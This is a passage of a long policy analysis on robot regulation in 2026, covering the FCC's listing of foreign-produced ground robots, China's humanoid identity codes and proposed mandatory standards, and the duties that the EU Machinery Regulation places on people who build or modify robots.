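The definition covers machines that move on the ground and operate at a distance from a human, on command or in response to sensor data. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* sets out the other conditions. The robot and its docking station must together weigh more than 4.4 lb (2 kg). The robot must have a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a wired or wireless network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation. The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, and the definition expressly includes AI model weights.

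These thresholds are low. Humanoids and four-legged robots meet them, and so do most warehouse robots, delivery robots, robot lawnmowers and robot vacuum cleaners. Even ToddlerBot, the lightest of the open designs compared earlier, exceeds the weight threshold. A maker could stay below the thresholds by leaving out the network connection or keeping it very slow, but then the robot could not stream video or easily download a new AI model. In August the FCC added that factory vehicles following a fixed path may also count (Crowell & Moring, *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, 2026).

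The robot entry leaves out connected cars and trucks, rail vehicles, underwater vehicles and drones, which have their own entry. It also leaves out medical devices, including surgical robots and powered wheelchairs, and industrial arms fixed in one place. Physical danger is unlikely to have been the basis for the entry, since it covers robot vacuum cleaners, which can do little worse than trip someone, but not fixed industrial arms, which can crush a worker's skull.

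### The domestic-content test

A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is a "domestic end product" under the rules for federal purchasing. To qualify, a robot must be manufactured in the United States, whatever its maker's nationality, and American components must account for more than 65 percent of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company in Ohio assembles a humanoid from parts costing $10,000. It pays $4,000 for Chinese motors and gear reducers, $1,500 for a computer from Taiwan, and $4,500 for an American frame, battery and wiring. American parts make up 45 percent of the cost, so the robot counts as foreign-produced even though American workers built it. If the company switches to American motors that cost $7,000, the total rises to $13,000 and the American share to about 88 percent, enough to pass even the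 2029 test.

The rule is hard on small firms that buy ready-made parts. A start-up that depends on cheap Chinese motors and gear reducers may be unable to sell its robot in its home market.

Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's purchasing rules give credit for components from certain partner countries, but the FCC's listing uses the stricter civilian test, so a Japanese gear reducer counts the same as a Chinese one. The law firm also points out that foreign design doesn't disqualify a robot, although it did disqualify products under the earlier router listing. A robot designed in Beijing, with software written there, can count as domestic if its maker builds it in the United States from mostly American parts.

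### Approval from the Department of War

The maker of a foreign-produced robot can apply for a conditional approval, which takes that model off the list. Only the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, can grant one, and it must receive the application by 1 January 2028.

Applicants must disclose their ownership, their directors' nationalities and any influence by foreign governments. They must also list every part with its country of origin, explain why they don't build the robot in the United States, and name the suppliers they could not replace. They must submit a dated plan for moving production there, including planned investment, new jobs and factory space. Sidley notes that a company officer must certify the application and that the department's decisions are final. A company that breaks the terms of its approval loses it and cannot apply again.

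Steptoe's summary of the required information includes nothing about emergency stops, speed limits or what happens when the robot falls over. The department could presumably ask about them, but applicants get no credit on the form for having solved these problems.

The first approvals came on 9 September 2026 and went to four robotic lawnmowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*. A timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Addition of foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* (2026) lists five updates with robot approvals between 18 September and 2 December. Some companies can therefore get approval quickly. But a workshop that sells 20 robots a year can't spread the cost of lawyers and a new factory over many thousands of machines, as a large manufacturer can, and it may not have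 a factory to move.

### Older models, updates and the market since July

The listing applies only to new models. Companies can still import and sell any robot that the FCC authorized before 28 July, and owners can keep using theirs. The rule also does not stop federal agencies from buying foreign robots, according to the FCC's fact sheet (FCC, 2026).

Since December 2025, FCC rules have excluded equipment on the Covered List from the procedures for modifying authorized devices, including their software. The listing would therefore have stopped security patches for hundreds of older models, leaving them more vulnerable to the attacks that worried the government. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), published the same day as the listing, allowed software and firmware updates that protect consumers until at least 1 January 2029.

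The waiver does not cover hardware. A manufacturer fitting an older robot with a better brake or a safer battery might need separate permission, depending on whether the change affects the authorized equipment. *Covered List Roundup*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the first such permission for a robot. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* identifies the recipient as Intel, for its factory robots. The Wiley alert also says the FCC has not settled its permanent rules for older equipment, so companies can't be sure how long they can sell it.

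Little has changed for shoppers so far. In September, at least six weeks after the listing, the Chinese company Roborock launched a new vacuum cleaner in the United States. Roborock may well have obtained authorization for it before July, since companies often apply long before a launch. The listing should affect shoppers more as older models go out of date. *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026) describes Chinese companies as still working out what the measure means for their future products.

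Congress may add a narrower rule. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill targets humanoid robots from foreign adversaries, which would affect countries like China but not Sweden.

### The security case and its critics

The government gives two reasons for the listing. The first is espionage and sabotage, since an attacker could take control of a networked robot or use its cameras and microphones to spy on people in homes and factories. The second is that if Americans come to depend on foreign robots and parts, a foreign government could cut off the supply.

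There is evidence for the first worry. According to Sidley, the determination cites a 2026 vulnerability that exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take over several Unitree models. An infected robot could then infect others nearby. Because the flaw could give a stranger control of a 35 kg humanoid, it is a safety problem as much as a security one.

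But these are examples of bad software, which a company can write anywhere. Vacuum Wars' *Why Is US Restricting New Foreign Robot Vacuums* notes that the government has not accused anyone of using today's robot vacuums for espionage or sabotage. The listing also leaves older, possibly vulnerable models on sale, while a new model with the flaw repaired in hardware needs an approval. An American-made robot with foreign software is still allowed. If the fear is that Beijing could order a Chinese company to misuse its robots, the company's ownership and the origin of its software matter more than where the robots are assembled. The Commerce Department took that approach with connected cars, in a rule that targets links to China or Russia and gives carmakers several model years to adjust.

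Six days before the listing, Robbins (2026) testified to Congress for the drone and robot trade association AUVSI and agreed that the government should act early. Global shipments of humanoids had quintupled in 2025 but were still in the low tens of thousands, so he expected little disruption. He wanted Congress to restrict finished robots from adversary countries, study components first and protect allies by law. The FCC's listing covers allies too and counts the cost of every foreign component from the start.

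The supply argument is stronger. Whether Americans could still get robots during a trade war depends directly on where companies make them and their parts, so a factory in Sweden or Japan is only partly reassuring. A test based on location is also harder to evade than one based on nationality, since a Chinese manufacturer could set up a company in Singapore within days but would need years to move a supply chain. But American buyers will have fewer and more expensive robots to choose from until domestic production grows.

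### Testing safety or testing origin

The two gates stop goods at the same place but ask for different things:

| | Hoverboards, from 2016 | Ground robots, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a new model needs | Compliance with UL 2272 | American manufacture and enough American parts, or an approval |
| Safe model made abroad | Can enter | Cannot enter without an approval |
| Unsafe model made in America | Risks a recall | Passes this gate |
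| Models already sold | Risk a recall if they miss the standard | Remain legal |
| How a foreign maker can get in | Improve the product | Move production or win an approval |

This changes manufacturers' incentives. In the condition for compliance, market access (M) gives a company a reason to pay for a safety feature only if the company would lose the market without that feature. A hoverboard factory that bought better cells and circuits could sell to Americans again. A foreign robot maker is still shut out even if it spends a million dollars on preventing falls, while an American competitor can get its authorization without spending anything on that. The American firm may have other reasons to care, including lawsuits and the CPSC's power to order recalls, but the FCC's authorization requirement doesn't give it another.

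The listing could make the robots on sale less safe for a few years. Suppose a foreign company develops a humanoid that reliably detects a person before it steps backwards. The company can't sell the new model without an approval, but it can keep selling the old one, which lacks this ability. If the improvement needs only software, the waiver may let the company add it to the old model, provided the FCC accepts it as an update that mitigates harm to consumers. If the improvement needs another sensor, the company has to ask for permission.

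The CPSC could try its hoverboard method on household robots. UL already has a standard for consumer and service robots, UL 3300, and American shops could ask for certificates as they did in 2016. But when Howell sent his letter, the 52 hoverboard fires had a common cause and a laboratory test addressed it. Robots can hurt people in many more ways, such as falling, pinching fingers, dropping a pan of hot oil or misunderstanding an instruction, and nobody can test an AI model for every kitchen. The CPSC could more realistically start with a letter about one well-understood hazard, such as batteries or a missing power cut-off.

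### Up to five robots for personal use

The FCC's exemption for home-built devices is much older than the Covered List. Under section 15.23 of its rules, a device needs no authorization if the builder does not market it, does not make it from a kit, and makes no more than five for personal use. Builders who can't measure radio emissions must use good engineering practice to meet the technical limits as closely as they can, and they must switch the device off if the FCC tells them it is causing harmful interference.

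The exemption applies to radio-frequency devices in general and does not exclude robots, so it covers a home-built humanoid with Wi-Fi. The Covered List works by denying authorizations, so it does not restrict a device that doesn't need one. The FCC has separately removed exemptions of this kind for companies the list names, such as Huawei, but its July notice makes clear that those rules do not apply to the new robot category, which the list identifies by place of production. The notice does not mention home-built robots, so the conclusion that they are exempt comes from reading the rules together, and the FCC could still decide otherwise.

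The exemption matters because many home-built robots would count as "foreign-produced". Someone who assembles the open humanoid Arcadian, with its Chinese motors, in a garage in Texas would probably miss the 65 percent threshold. The exemption still lets them build and use it. If they sell it to a neighbour, that counts as marketing and requires an authorization, and they could not honestly certify that the robot is not on the list.

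The FCC's exemption does not cover someone who assembles a complete kit, though the FAA's exemption for home-built drones does. A company that wanted to serve this market could instead publish the plans and let customers order the parts from several shops. Arcadian's builders already work this way.

The robot listing does not restrict those parts. Sidley explains that it excludes a motor or battery sold on its own. The drone listing is stricter because it also covers "critical components". Autonomy Global's *10 Things You Were Afraid to Ask* includes in this category the foreign motors and speed controllers that hobbyists use in racing drones. Listing parts is the only way the Covered List could affect people who build a machine themselves and never sell it. Even then, it can stop only new parts that need an authorization, such as radio transmitters. Bare electric motors generally don't need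 one.

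## China: an identity code for every humanoid robot

The United States now judges a new robot mainly by where it is built. China, whose companies have developed more than half of the world's humanoid models, has started by giving each humanoid an identity code. In mid-2026 a committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a standard for the 29-character codes and launched a national platform to record them. On 2 December the ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids, on subjects from electrical safety to emotional dependence.

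### Many makers, each with its own numbers

By July 2026 the ministry had counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). More than 100 companies make them, and they had no common rule for numbering their robots until the new standard, so two companies could give different machines the same serial number. Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证”* (2026), a report on the launch of the code, lists this problem among the reasons for the system, along with growing safety risks and unclear responsibility.

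Xie Shaofeng, the ministry official who chairs the committee, gave the example of a humanoid hurting someone. The user may have handled it wrongly or the product may have been defective, and it is hard to tell which without prompt, trustworthy data. Investigators of the Louisiana car crash faced the same question, with modified software as a third possible cause.

Officials also had commercial reasons. When the committee first met in December 2025, Huanqiu's *人形机器人产业迎利好* reported that incompatible interfaces were making it expensive for companies to work together, and that a lack of rules for using the robots was damaging trust in the market. A common code also helps repair shops and second-hand buyers, even when there has been no accident.

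### How the code follows a robot

Trock (2026), in *China Has So Many Humanoid Robots*, explains the four parts of the code:

| Characters | What they identify |
|---|---|
| 2 | Country, for sales across borders |
| 4 | Manufacturer |
| 6 | Make and model |
| 17 | The individual robot |

If the manufacturer's part contains only digits, as Trock describes it, the system has room for 10,000 builders. That is plenty for today's industry, but numbers could run short if every workshop and hobbyist needed one.

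Xinhua reports that the standard sets duties for each stage of a robot's life. The manufacturer must control quality throughout production and give the finished robot a code that nobody can change. Every humanoid sold or used in China must appear in the product information system. Before replacing a key part, a repair company must get permission from whoever manages the robot's record. After the replacement, it must link the code to the robot again and retest the robot. Before a robot is recycled, its stored data must be erased and all the links cancelled.

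The retesting rule does the most for safety. A stronger motor or a different battery can make a robot more dangerous, and a record that still listed the original parts would mislead an investigator. But as Xinhua describes it, the rule is aimed at repair companies, so an owner who fits a new motor at home may not know about it.

As of June, the platform had assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models, about half of the 400 models that the ministry counted six weeks later. Trock treats 28,000 as the number of humanoids operating in China, but it counts only those with codes. The ministry does not seem to have published a newer total. *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), from the news aggregator AiSeek, reports that China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. If that is right, thousands of new robots probably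 had no code in June, although some may have gone abroad.

The largest makers joined first. Unitree has connected all its robots to the platform, and more than 30 leading companies and the members of a 20-city working group have signed agreements to promote the system. Starting with the largest makers is sensible for harms that accumulate across many robots, but it leaves small builders until last.

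### Recommended and mandatory standards

Under China's Standardization Law, revised in 2017, only national standards can be mandatory. Nobody may produce, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory standard. The government only encourages companies to follow recommended standards, which include all industry standards. But a company that publicly declares that its product meets a recommended standard can be liable if the product doesn't, and a buyer can make the standard binding by writing it into a contract.

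Xinhua uses the word "must" for the duties in the June standard but does not give the standard's legal category. MIIT's founding plan gives the committee the job of writing industry standards, so the June standard very probably binds only those who agree to it. Officials have accordingly spread it by signing agreements instead of threatening fines. An official from the ministry's science department told Xinhua that the next step was to get people to use the codes wherever robots work.

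Binding rules are arriving more slowly than the number of announcements suggests:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Framework for humanoid standards | A plan |
| Mid-year | Identity code and lifecycle standard | Probably voluntary |
| 25 August | Draft guide calling for at least 100 standards by 2028 | A draft plan |
| October | First six national standards, in force from 1 April 2027 | Recommended |
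| 16 November | Five industry standards | Recommended |
| 30 November | Ethics guidelines for robot research | Guidance |
| 2 December | Nine proposed national standards | Mandatory if adopted |

The February framework sorts future standards into six areas: common basics (such as terminology), computing and AI models, limbs and components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* reports that more than 120 companies, research institutes and industrial users helped to develop it. The framework includes a scale that grades a robot's intelligence from level 1 to level 5. The August draft keeps the six areas and adds targets. The ministry wants more than 200 companies to apply and promote the standards by 2028. The draft also calls for national rules on identity codes.

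The six national standards of October contain the first detailed numbers. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the reference of one of them as GB/T 48317.2, in which the letter T marks a recommended standard. Five of the six set technical requirements and one describes a platform for testing robots in simulation. The newspaper Beijing Daily interviewed E Lei, whose organization, the Beijing humanoid robot centre, led the drafting of the part on movement. In *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), it reports requirements including these:

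- A robot should move no faster than 0.5 metres per second when it is close to people.
- It must update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second, and recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds.
- It must be able to walk steadily at 1 metre per second or faster on flat ground, carrying nothing.
- It must succeed in at least 90 percent of attempts to pick up a rigid object with one arm, and 85 percent for soft or fragile objects.
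- It should be able to move a load of more than 15 kg to a chosen place.

Only the first of these is mainly about safety. The second also helps, because a robot walking at 0.5 metres per second moves one centimetre in 20 milliseconds and so can react to a person before it has gone far. The others tell a factory manager whether the robot can do the job. The speed limit is a recommended maximum in a recommended standard, and a company that ignores it breaks no law, although Beijing Daily calls it a "red line".

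CNFOL's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026) reports that November's five industry standards cover intelligence evaluation, key components and robot training. These standards also lean towards performance.

### The nine proposals of December 2026

The nine proposed standards are much closer to ordinary safety law. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, lists their subjects, which fall into four groups:

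| Group | Proposed mandatory standards |
|---|---|
| Physical safety | Electrical safety; mechanical safety; chargers; electromagnetic compatibility |
| Security and privacy | Cryptography; sensitive personal data |
| Records and control | Data recording; management of the whole machine |
| Ethics | Ethical design |

A standard for chargers is a natural early choice after the American hoverboard fires. Electromagnetic compatibility means the robot neither disturbs other electronics nor malfunctions because of them, and laboratories have long tested appliances for both problems. Mechanical safety will be harder, because the usual advice for industrial machines is to cut the power, and a walking robot that loses power falls over.

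The ethics standard has had the most detailed publicity. According to Xinhua, it would set duties for developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers. A robot would have to keep reminding users that it is a robot while it is switched on, ask before any intimate physical contact, and have a single control that turns off its emotional mode. It could not encourage users to depend on it emotionally. Its maker would have to encrypt biometric data, and anyone scrapping the robot would have to permanently destroy its data. The emotional rules drew attention abroad, for example in The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026).

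The more important clause for enforcement would require each robot to carry a unique, tamper-proof code. If the ministry adopts it, a code that companies now use voluntarily will become mandatory. The standards on data recording and whole-machine management could supply the rest of what Xie asked for, because a code only identifies the robot. To determine whether the user or the product was at fault, an investigator also needs to know what the robot sensed, what commands it received and what its motors did.

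None of this is law yet. The notice, MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), asks for comments by 9 December on whether to start the nine projects. Most of the work comes after approval. The Standardization Administration of China approved 29 other mandatory projects this year, including one on the safety of AI agents. Its notice, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), told ministries to organize the drafting, public consultation and technical review.

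Officials had approved the October standards for development by April 2025, according to the Beijing government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025). The standards were published about 18 months later and will take effect almost two years after approval. AiSeek reports that the nine new standards also have an 18-month schedule. If the administration approves them early in 2027, the final texts should appear in the second half of 2028, when several hundred thousand more humanoids could be in use.

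### Inspections and fines

Local market regulators, under the State Administration for Market Regulation, do most of the market surveillance in China. They take samples from shops and manufacturers' stocks and have laboratories test them, while customs officers check imports. Under the 2018 version of the Product Quality Law, a company must stop making or selling goods that fail a mandatory safety standard. The regulator confiscates the goods and any illegal earnings, and fines the company one to three times their value. In serious cases the company can lose its business licence, and managers can go to prison if the product causes serious harm.

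Because the fine depends on the value of the goods, it deters large companies much more than small workshops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot sells for 30,000 yuan and that testing one model against all the mandatory standards costs 500,000 yuan. A company that sells 1,000 untested robots risks a fine of up to 90 million yuan, so testing is worth the money even if the chance of getting caught is only 0.6 percent. A workshop that sells five robots risks at most 450,000 yuan. That is less than the cost of testing, so the fine alone would not make testing worthwhile even if the workshop were certain to be caught. If the regulator also confiscated the robots, worth another 150,000 yuan, testing would be worth the money only if the regulator caught such workshops at least five times out of six.

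A mandatory standard does not by itself require a certificate before sale. China's compulsory certification scheme, known as CCC, bans the sale of products in an official catalogue unless they carry its mark. If humanoids were added to the catalogue, customs officers and online shops could ask for the certificate, as they could with the UL certificate for hoverboards. Even a workshop with five robots would then have to pay for testing.

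The identity code could cheaply make violations easier to detect. An online marketplace could refuse any humanoid whose code is missing from the platform, and an inspector could look up a robot's model without opening it. These checks would catch sellers who never registered, but not a registered company that secretly fitted a weaker brake after the test.

### Home-built robots, new software and exports

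Published accounts of the code do not mention robots that people build for themselves. Read literally, a rule for every humanoid "used" in China covers a student's home-built one. But the code begins by identifying a country and a registered manufacturer, and nobody has explained how a student would get a manufacturer's number or who would test the robot.

A mandatory standard would leave a similar gap. The Standardization Law forbids anyone to "produce" a product that fails to meet one, which could include building it at home. But the fines come from the Product Quality Law, which defines a product as something made for sale. The fines therefore cover a workshop that sells five robots, but a hobbyist who builds one to keep is effectively exempt, even though China has no written exemption for home-built humanoids.

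The science ministry's ethics guidelines come closer to covering hobbyists and university laboratories, because they apply to research and development rather than sales. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that developers should build in a way for a person to take control of, pause, adjust or stop the robot. Among the Chinese texts on robots from 2026, this comes closest to a general requirement for an emergency stop. Because it is guidance, compliance depends on developers' goodwill or on pressure from their employers and funders.

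Modified software is a bigger problem because it affects robots that already have identity codes. The June rules, as reported, require a new test when somebody changes a key part, but they have no equivalent requirement for software. If an owner installs a fork that removes the speed limit of 0.5 metres per second near people, the robot could approach a child at twice the recommended speed. Its motors, identity code and platform entry would be unchanged, so an inspector who looked it up would find nothing wrong.

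China has already had trouble enforcing safety rules for electric bicycles. A mandatory standard has limited them to 25 km/h since 2019, and many cities require number plates. Riders and repair shops removed the speed limiters anyway, because customers wanted faster bicycles and the plates only identified the owner. A revised standard, in force since September 2025, requires manufacturers to make the battery, controller and speed limiter harder to tamper with.

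The ministry could do something similar for humanoids without closing their software. The data recorder could store a digital fingerprint of the control software and AI model each time the robot starts. Changing the software would stay legal, but the record would show when someone had done it. This would settle many of the disputes that Xie described. An owner could get around this by disconnecting the recorder, unless the robot were built not to move without it.

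A code also helps only if someone can read it. Trock expects the system to make a robot's movements easier to trace, but nothing in Xinhua's account suggests that robots will broadcast their codes as American drones do. Without broadcasts, the police could read the code of a robot that is still at the scene of an accident in a shopping centre, but not the code of one that someone has used for a burglary and taken home.

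The system mostly excludes exports. The duty to register covers robots sold or used in China, and the Standardization Law leaves the technical requirements for exported goods to the contract between seller and buyer. A foreign customer could therefore order a humanoid without a safety feature that Chinese law required at home. Many manufacturers would probably keep the feature anyway, because running two production lines costs more than fitting the same part to every robot.

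Chinese grades and codes don't count for much abroad either. Robot Today points out that a Chinese intelligence grade has no standing in the North American system, where the company that installs the robot must assess the risks of each job and workplace. That approach makes sense for safety, because a robot that is safe stacking boxes behind a fence may be dangerous carrying soup in a nursing home. No Chinese grade or code exempts a new model from the American bar on foreign-made robots.

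### The companies that help write the rules

The committee behind the code includes leaders of the industry it regulates. A ministry official chairs it, but four of the five deputy chairs in MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) come from robot companies: Unitree, AgiBot and the two companies that run the humanoid robot centres in Beijing and Shanghai. TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025) reports that the ministry proposed 65 members, including university researchers and senior executives of Huawei, ZTE and the carmaker XPeng. According to Stan, the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are also helping to draft the mandatory ethics standard.

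The main argument for involving the companies is that they know things officials don't. E Lei told Beijing Daily that a humanoid that checks its own body fewer than 200 times a second can barely move, or moves too awkwardly to work. Someone who had never built one could easily have picked a number that was useless or impossible to meet. The authorities also wanted guidance before companies had built large numbers of incompatible robots, and in such a young industry few people outside them could have provided it.

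Companies are also more likely to follow a standard they helped to write. Unitree, whose founder is a deputy chair, put all its robots on the platform without the threat of a fine. Some standards also help newcomers. E Lei compares common interfaces to standard screw holes in cars, which let a parts maker design one product for many customers. Common interfaces could matter more than any testing fee to a small builder who buys all their parts ready-made.

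The argument against this is that established companies benefit when entering the market becomes expensive. A test that costs 500,000 yuan adds 50 yuan to the price of each robot for a company that sells 10,000 of them, and 100,000 yuan for a workshop that sells five. This can happen without bad intentions, because engineers naturally propose tests that resemble the ones they already run and limits that their own robots already meet.

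Taking part can also benefit a company in other ways. Daimon Robotics makes robot touch sensors that contain tiny cameras, and the Gasgoo article presents it as the only such company among the drafters. That is good advertising, and helping to draft the standards could also give Daimon some influence over how they describe touch. Peng Zhihui, the co-founder of AgiBot and another deputy chair, has called for standards on touch sensing in particular.

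The October numbers are mixed evidence on whether the leaders have made the standard hard for others to meet. E Lei describes them as a floor, not a ceiling, and says that start-ups and customers took part in the discussions. The walking requirement is easy. Tiangong Ultra, a robot from E Lei's own centre, ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at a robot sports event in 2026, which is more than eleven times the required speed. The handling requirements are harder for small robots, though failing them would not make a robot dangerous. Arcadian has no hands, so it would fail every grasping test, and the 3.4 kg ToddlerBot almost certainly couldn't carry a 15 kg load.

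While these standards remain recommended, such robots can stay on the market, though a factory or a public hospital may refuse to buy them. The Standardization Law offers some protection because it reserves mandatory standards for purposes such as health, safety, national security and the environment. A minimum load of 15 kg would be hard to justify on those grounds, but a limit on how hard a robot can pinch a finger would be easy to justify. The mechanical safety standard therefore matters most to small builders, especially whether it accepts a cheap test that a workshop can run itself. The ministry gave them seven days to comment on the proposal, compared with 30 for the August draft, but they should get another chance once the text is available.

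## The European Union: safety duties for those who build or alter machines

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will put a manufacturer's duties on people who build machines for their own use, and on many who alter machines that someone else made. A student in Lisbon who builds a humanoid for personal use will then have most of the legal duties of a robot company. A student who does the same in Texas apparently needs no permit, and one in Beijing probably risks no fine.

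The Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and covers most powered machines with moving parts, including humanoids, warehouse robots and 3D printers. It leaves out weapons, aircraft, cars, and machines specially built for research and temporary use in a laboratory. It also leaves out household appliances, such as robot vacuum cleaners, which come under separate EU rules on electrical and radio equipment. It is less clear whether a humanoid that folds laundry counts as a household appliance.

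### Builders who count as manufacturers

Under the Regulation, a manufacturer is anyone who makes a machine, or has one designed or made, and markets it under their own name. Anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use is also a manufacturer. The definition covers individuals as well as companies and has no exception for hobbyists. According to the Regulation's explanatory recitals, a machine built for the builder's own use must comply before the builder first uses it.

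On this wording, the student in Lisbon who assembles the open humanoid Arcadian in a bedroom must assess its risks, write a technical file, sign a declaration and attach a CE mark. A university that builds the same robot for a short laboratory project may be exempt. The old directive already placed this duty on people who build machines for their own use. The duty makes sense for a factory that builds a special press for its own production line, because a worker can lose a hand in that press as easily as in one the factory bought.

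A company can't avoid the rules by selling a robot without its software, because a machine that lacks only the software for the use its manufacturer intends still counts as complete. A bare robot body with no particular use may instead be "partly completed machinery". Its maker then has lighter duties, and whoever finishes the robot becomes the manufacturer.

Software that performs a safety function is a product in its own right if its developer supplies it separately and commercially, even if it is free. A company that gives away a collision-avoidance program therefore has duties under the Regulation. A volunteer who publishes a fork without a speed limit normally does not, because the volunteer isn't supplying it commercially. The person who installs the fork may have duties instead.

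### When an alteration makes someone responsible

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes over the manufacturer's duties for it. The change can be physical or digital, and it is substantial if it meets three conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. The machine then needs guards or protective devices that involve changing its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

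Ordinary repairs don't count as long as the machine still complies.

The third condition could fail to cover some dangerous software changes. If a warehouse operator deletes a robot's speed limit, the risk clearly increases. But a lawyer could argue that the obvious remedy, restoring the limit, involves no new protective device and has nothing to do with stability. An authority that disagreed could cite the recitals, which use the broader phrase "new significant protective measures".

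The first condition matters most for open robots. A manufacturer that advertises its humanoid as a platform for customers' own software has arguably foreseen that they will replace the software it came with. If so, replacing it is not a substantial change, but the manufacturer should have covered it in the original risk assessment. A careful manufacturer will therefore list the changes it has planned for and state that customers make any others on their own responsibility. Manufacturers can thus use the manual to settle part of a long-running legal argument over who should be responsible for modified open robots.

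As an exception, a non-professional user who substantially modifies their own machine for their own use does not become a manufacturer.

| Who does what | Has a manufacturer's duties? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a humanoid under its own name | Yes |
| A factory builds a robot for its own production line | Yes |
| A hobbyist builds a humanoid to use at home | Yes, on the wording of the Regulation |
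| A business substantially modifies a robot it owns | Yes |
| A private owner substantially modifies a robot for their own use | No |

The third and fifth rows are inconsistent. Someone who builds a 20 kg humanoid from published plans, including the recommended power cut-off, has to produce a technical file, while someone who buys a 35 kg humanoid, fits stronger motors and deletes the speed limit has no duties. One defence of the exception is that the bought robot had been assessed before it was altered, and the authorities could hardly check every owner's changes. But they can't check what the first person builds at home either, so the same exception should probably apply to both.

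### From risk assessment to CE mark

Conformity assessment starts with the manufacturer's risk assessment. The manufacturer defines what the machine is for and how people might predictably misuse it, identifies the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be. It must then design out hazards where it can, add protective measures against those that remain, and rely on warnings only for risks that neither step can address.

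The results go into a technical file, which the manufacturer keeps for at least ten years. The manufacturer then signs a declaration that the machine meets the EU's safety requirements and attaches the CE mark, the two letters found on most electrical goods in Europe. For most machines, the mark means only that the manufacturer claims to comply and no outsider has examined the machine, though many buyers take it for official approval.

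In certain cases, the Regulation requires a notified body to examine the design, the manufacturer's quality system or the individual machine. A notified body is an outside testing organization that a national government has found competent.

| Kind of machine | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and a few other listed products | A notified body |
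| Chainsaws, certain presses, sensors that detect people, and other listed products | The manufacturer, if it follows official standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
| Everything else, including most humanoids | The manufacturer |

The first row applies only when a learning system performs a safety function, such as noticing a person and stopping the robot. Even then, the outside check may be narrow. According to *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), guidance from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, a notified body assesses only the embedded learning system and leaves the rest of the machine to the manufacturer. This division works better for a factory robot bolted to the floor than for a humanoid, because a humanoid's weight, motors and load all affect how safely it stops.

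It is also unclear which systems count as self-evolving. Many robots run a frozen neural network, one that learned from data during development and no longer changes in use. In the recitals, the EU limits the outside check to systems that can learn or evolve, and excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only for certain automated functions. A frozen network can't evolve, but nobody programmed its behaviour line by line. The EU's reasons for the check include opacity and dependence on data, which are also problems with a frozen network. A manufacturer can avoid the question by putting the safety function in simple, separate code that the network can't override, much as comma.ai does with the panda.

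A robot must keep records of changes to its software, regardless of who assesses it. It must identify the software it needs to operate safely and be able to display this information at any time. It must also collect evidence of any changes to that software, authorized or not. The control system must be able to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. These records come close to the digital fingerprint that China's humanoid code would need to reveal a fork.

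### A rented humanoid with a new AI model

Suppose a firm with six employees buys ten CE-marked humanoid robots from a European importer. The manufacturer designed them to move boxes in warehouses. The firm replaces the AI model that selects the robots' actions with an open-weights model that it has trained to serve drinks. It then rents the robots to conference organizers.

The firm is probably a distributor because it rents out the robots, and the European Commission's general guide to product rules treats hiring out a product as one way of supplying it. A distributor becomes the manufacturer if it modifies a product in a way that *might* affect compliance, a much lower threshold than substantial modification. The new model easily meets that threshold, since the original risk assessment was based on trained warehouse staff rather than guests carrying drinks.

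If the firm used the robots only in its own canteen, it would not be supplying them to anyone, and the test for a substantial modification would apply. The new model would probably meet that test too, because working in a crowd creates new hazards and the robots would need a better way of detecting people, connected to their safety controls. But if the original manufacturer had planned for customers to install such models and had assessed robots working among crowds, the firm might have no new duties.

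As the manufacturer of the rented robots, the firm has to do the following before it hires them out:

- Assess the risks of the new use, including predictable misuse such as a guest handing the robot a child to hold.
- Compile a technical file and sign a declaration in its own name.
- Put its name, its address and a CE mark on each robot.
- Supply instructions in a language the customer understands.

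If it later finds that the robots don't comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall them. If they are dangerous, it must also tell the authorities.

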